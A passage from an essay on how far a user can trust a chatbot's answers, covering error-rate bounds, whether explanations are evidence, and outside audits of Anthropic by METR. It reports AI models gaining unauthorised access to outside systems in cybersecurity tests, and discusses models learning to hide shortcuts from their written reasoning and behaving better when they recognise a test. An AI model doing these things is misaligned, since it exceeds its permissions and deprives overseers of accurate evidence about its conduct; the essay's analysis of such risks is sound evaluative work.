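The chance that the true error rate is below the bound depends on what else the manager knows, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The bound also isn't an estimate of the error rate. She knows very little if she has only her four checks, but if a published test has already shown a model to be accurate on similar questions, the checks add a little to good evidence.

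The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same, that future questions resemble past ones, and that the checks catch errors. All three assumptions are shaky for a chatbot:

| What happened during the 299 answers | What the record now supports |
|---|---|
| The developer replaced the model after the 200th | Below 3.0%, from the last 99 answers |
| Only nine of the questions were about contracts | Below 28% for contracts |
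| The checks caught only half of any errors | Below 2.0% |

Earlier answers still provide some evidence about an updated model, since it usually has much in common with the old one, but they no longer support the bound. Someone who checks one answer a week would need almost six years to reach 299, and no chatbot is likely to stay unchanged for that long. Checking with a second chatbot is faster, but it won't catch mistakes that both make. Repeated questions about the same clause don't count as separate tests.

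People are also poor at predicting, from the questions a model gets right, which others it will get right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples in which participants learned whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly, then predicted how it would do on another. The predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities didn't always fit them. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people would choose to give it, because its successes had encouraged them to rely on it for questions it got wrong. Newer models may fail on fewer questions, but users who see fewer failures also have less chance to learn where the model fails.

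*Evaluating expertise* contrasts judging experts only by their past accuracy with examining what makes them accurate, which gives a better idea of how far their expertise extends. If the chatbot found "ninety days" in the contract, its method should also work on an unusual contract. If it recalled what most contracts say, it could get an unusual one wrong even after a hundred correct answers about standard ones.

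### What a convincing reason proves

The value of an explanation depends on how often wrong answers come with equally good ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones come with reasons that the user finds convincing. Then:

P(right | convincing reasons) = 0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*)

| | Reasons that hardly discriminate | Reasons that discriminate well |
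|---|---|---|
| Right answers with convincing reasons (*a*) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers with convincing reasons (*b*) | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of being right after convincing reasons | 82% | 95% |
| Chance of being right after unconvincing reasons | 67% | 33% |

If reasons barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a user who knows nothing else about a yes-or-no question should follow the answer even when she finds the reasons weak, because it is still right two times in three. Reading the reasons therefore can't improve her decisions. If they help a lot, she should take the opposite answer when she finds them weak, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 88%. Irlenbusch similarly argues that transparency in general improves calibration only when the information helps users with tasks such as telling reliable systems from unreliable ones.

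The experiment on faulty moral reasoning gives some idea of realistic values. In it, 84% of readers reported no error when the reasoning was intact, 61% when a step was missing, and 31% when the reasoning contained a contradiction. If every right answer came with intact reasoning and every wrong one had a missing step, finding no error would raise the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 85%. If every wrong answer had a contradiction instead, the probability would rise to 92%. Both figures are on the high side, since wrong answers can also come with reasoning that nobody would fault.

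Reasons are better evidence when they are faithful, meaning they describe what actually produced the answer. Training could make a model's reasons less faithful by accident. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what it writes about them, the model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Suppose it takes 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks both before and after this training, but mentions 30 of them before and 10 after. Anyone who judges it by its written reasoning will think it takes two-thirds fewer shortcuts than it did before.

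This kind of training would raise *b* in the formula. The model would leave out the signs of a bad answer, so convincing reasons would become weaker evidence. Brewer's warning about demeanour applies here too, because a sign of quality loses its value once producing the sign is rewarded as much as having the quality.

Users can sometimes test whether an explanation is faithful. The manager could change ninety days to sixty in a copy of the contract and give that copy to the chatbot. If it still answers "ninety" and cites the clause, the clause was not the source of its answer. As in Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust, she changes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect changes.

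### Relying on someone else's checks

Few users can check 299 answers or run experiments on a model's reasons, so most would have to rely on someone who has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done the best-documented recent audits of a leading AI company, Anthropic. The audits concern catastrophic risks, not the accuracy of everyday answers, so they give the manager no reason to believe what a model tells her about notice periods. But they show how much outsiders can confirm when the company holds most of the evidence.

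Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

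The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion but couldn't confirm the evidence independently. They could also compare the internal version with the public one, and the examples Anthropic had withheld led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on a track record when it argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. But the report acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so the record of earlier models may not apply to new ones. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even thousands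 of clean results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months later, when Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

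Giving the auditor better access did not let the public check much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the conclusions, so their trust in Anthropic depends on their trust in its auditor.

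*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR depends on the companies for information as well. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

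These ties weaken METR's favourable findings more than its critical ones. An auditor who wanted to please Anthropic would have called the risk low whatever the evidence, but would probably not have called the report far from adequate. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it required no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

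Preparing files for an outside auditor can also expose errors in a company's account of its own record before the auditor reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three. While assembling transcripts for outside review by METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

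Financial auditors have agreed rules for what a company must report and how to check it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing similar exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Factual accuracy is much easier to audit because the answers are known. A useful audit for the manager would name the version of the chatbot, test it on contracts like hers, and disclose the number of questions, the number of errors, and who paid for the test.

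### Whether people meet the same standards

One could object that hardly anyone holds people to such standards. The manager never asked her colleague for 299 checked answers, and Zholia Alemi's patients didn't inspect her degree. Expert judgement may also deserve less deference than it gets. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He had argued earlier that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. Because that claim is limited to uncertain cases, it wouldn't apply to an astronomer who predicts an eclipse.

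The objection is right that people may use a machine before it is nearly perfect. It has to be better than the available alternative, which takes less evidence to show. If the colleague is wrong about 10% of the time, 29 checked answers without an error are enough to put the 95% upper bound on the chatbot's error rate below his. Even that much checking would be excessive for a harmless question.

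But we usually have evidence about people that we lack about machines. The manager has spent her life learning which human abilities tend to go together and how people behave when a task is beyond them. She has had far less time to learn how chatbots fail, and much of what she learned may be about models that no longer exist. Her colleague may also have to explain himself if he is wrong, which gives him a reason to check the contract before he answers.

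It is also reasonable to ask more of a source that millions of people share, because each error can reach all of them and the cost of testing is spread across them. Testers would need 2,995 correct answers in a row to bring the bound on the error rate below 0.1%. A developer could attempt this for every new version, though no office could demand it of a colleague.

Demanding too much proof can also lead to more errors. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, but the manager avoids it because nobody has shown that its error rate is below 1%. If she instead asks the colleague, who is wrong 10% of the time, she will get twice as many wrong answers.
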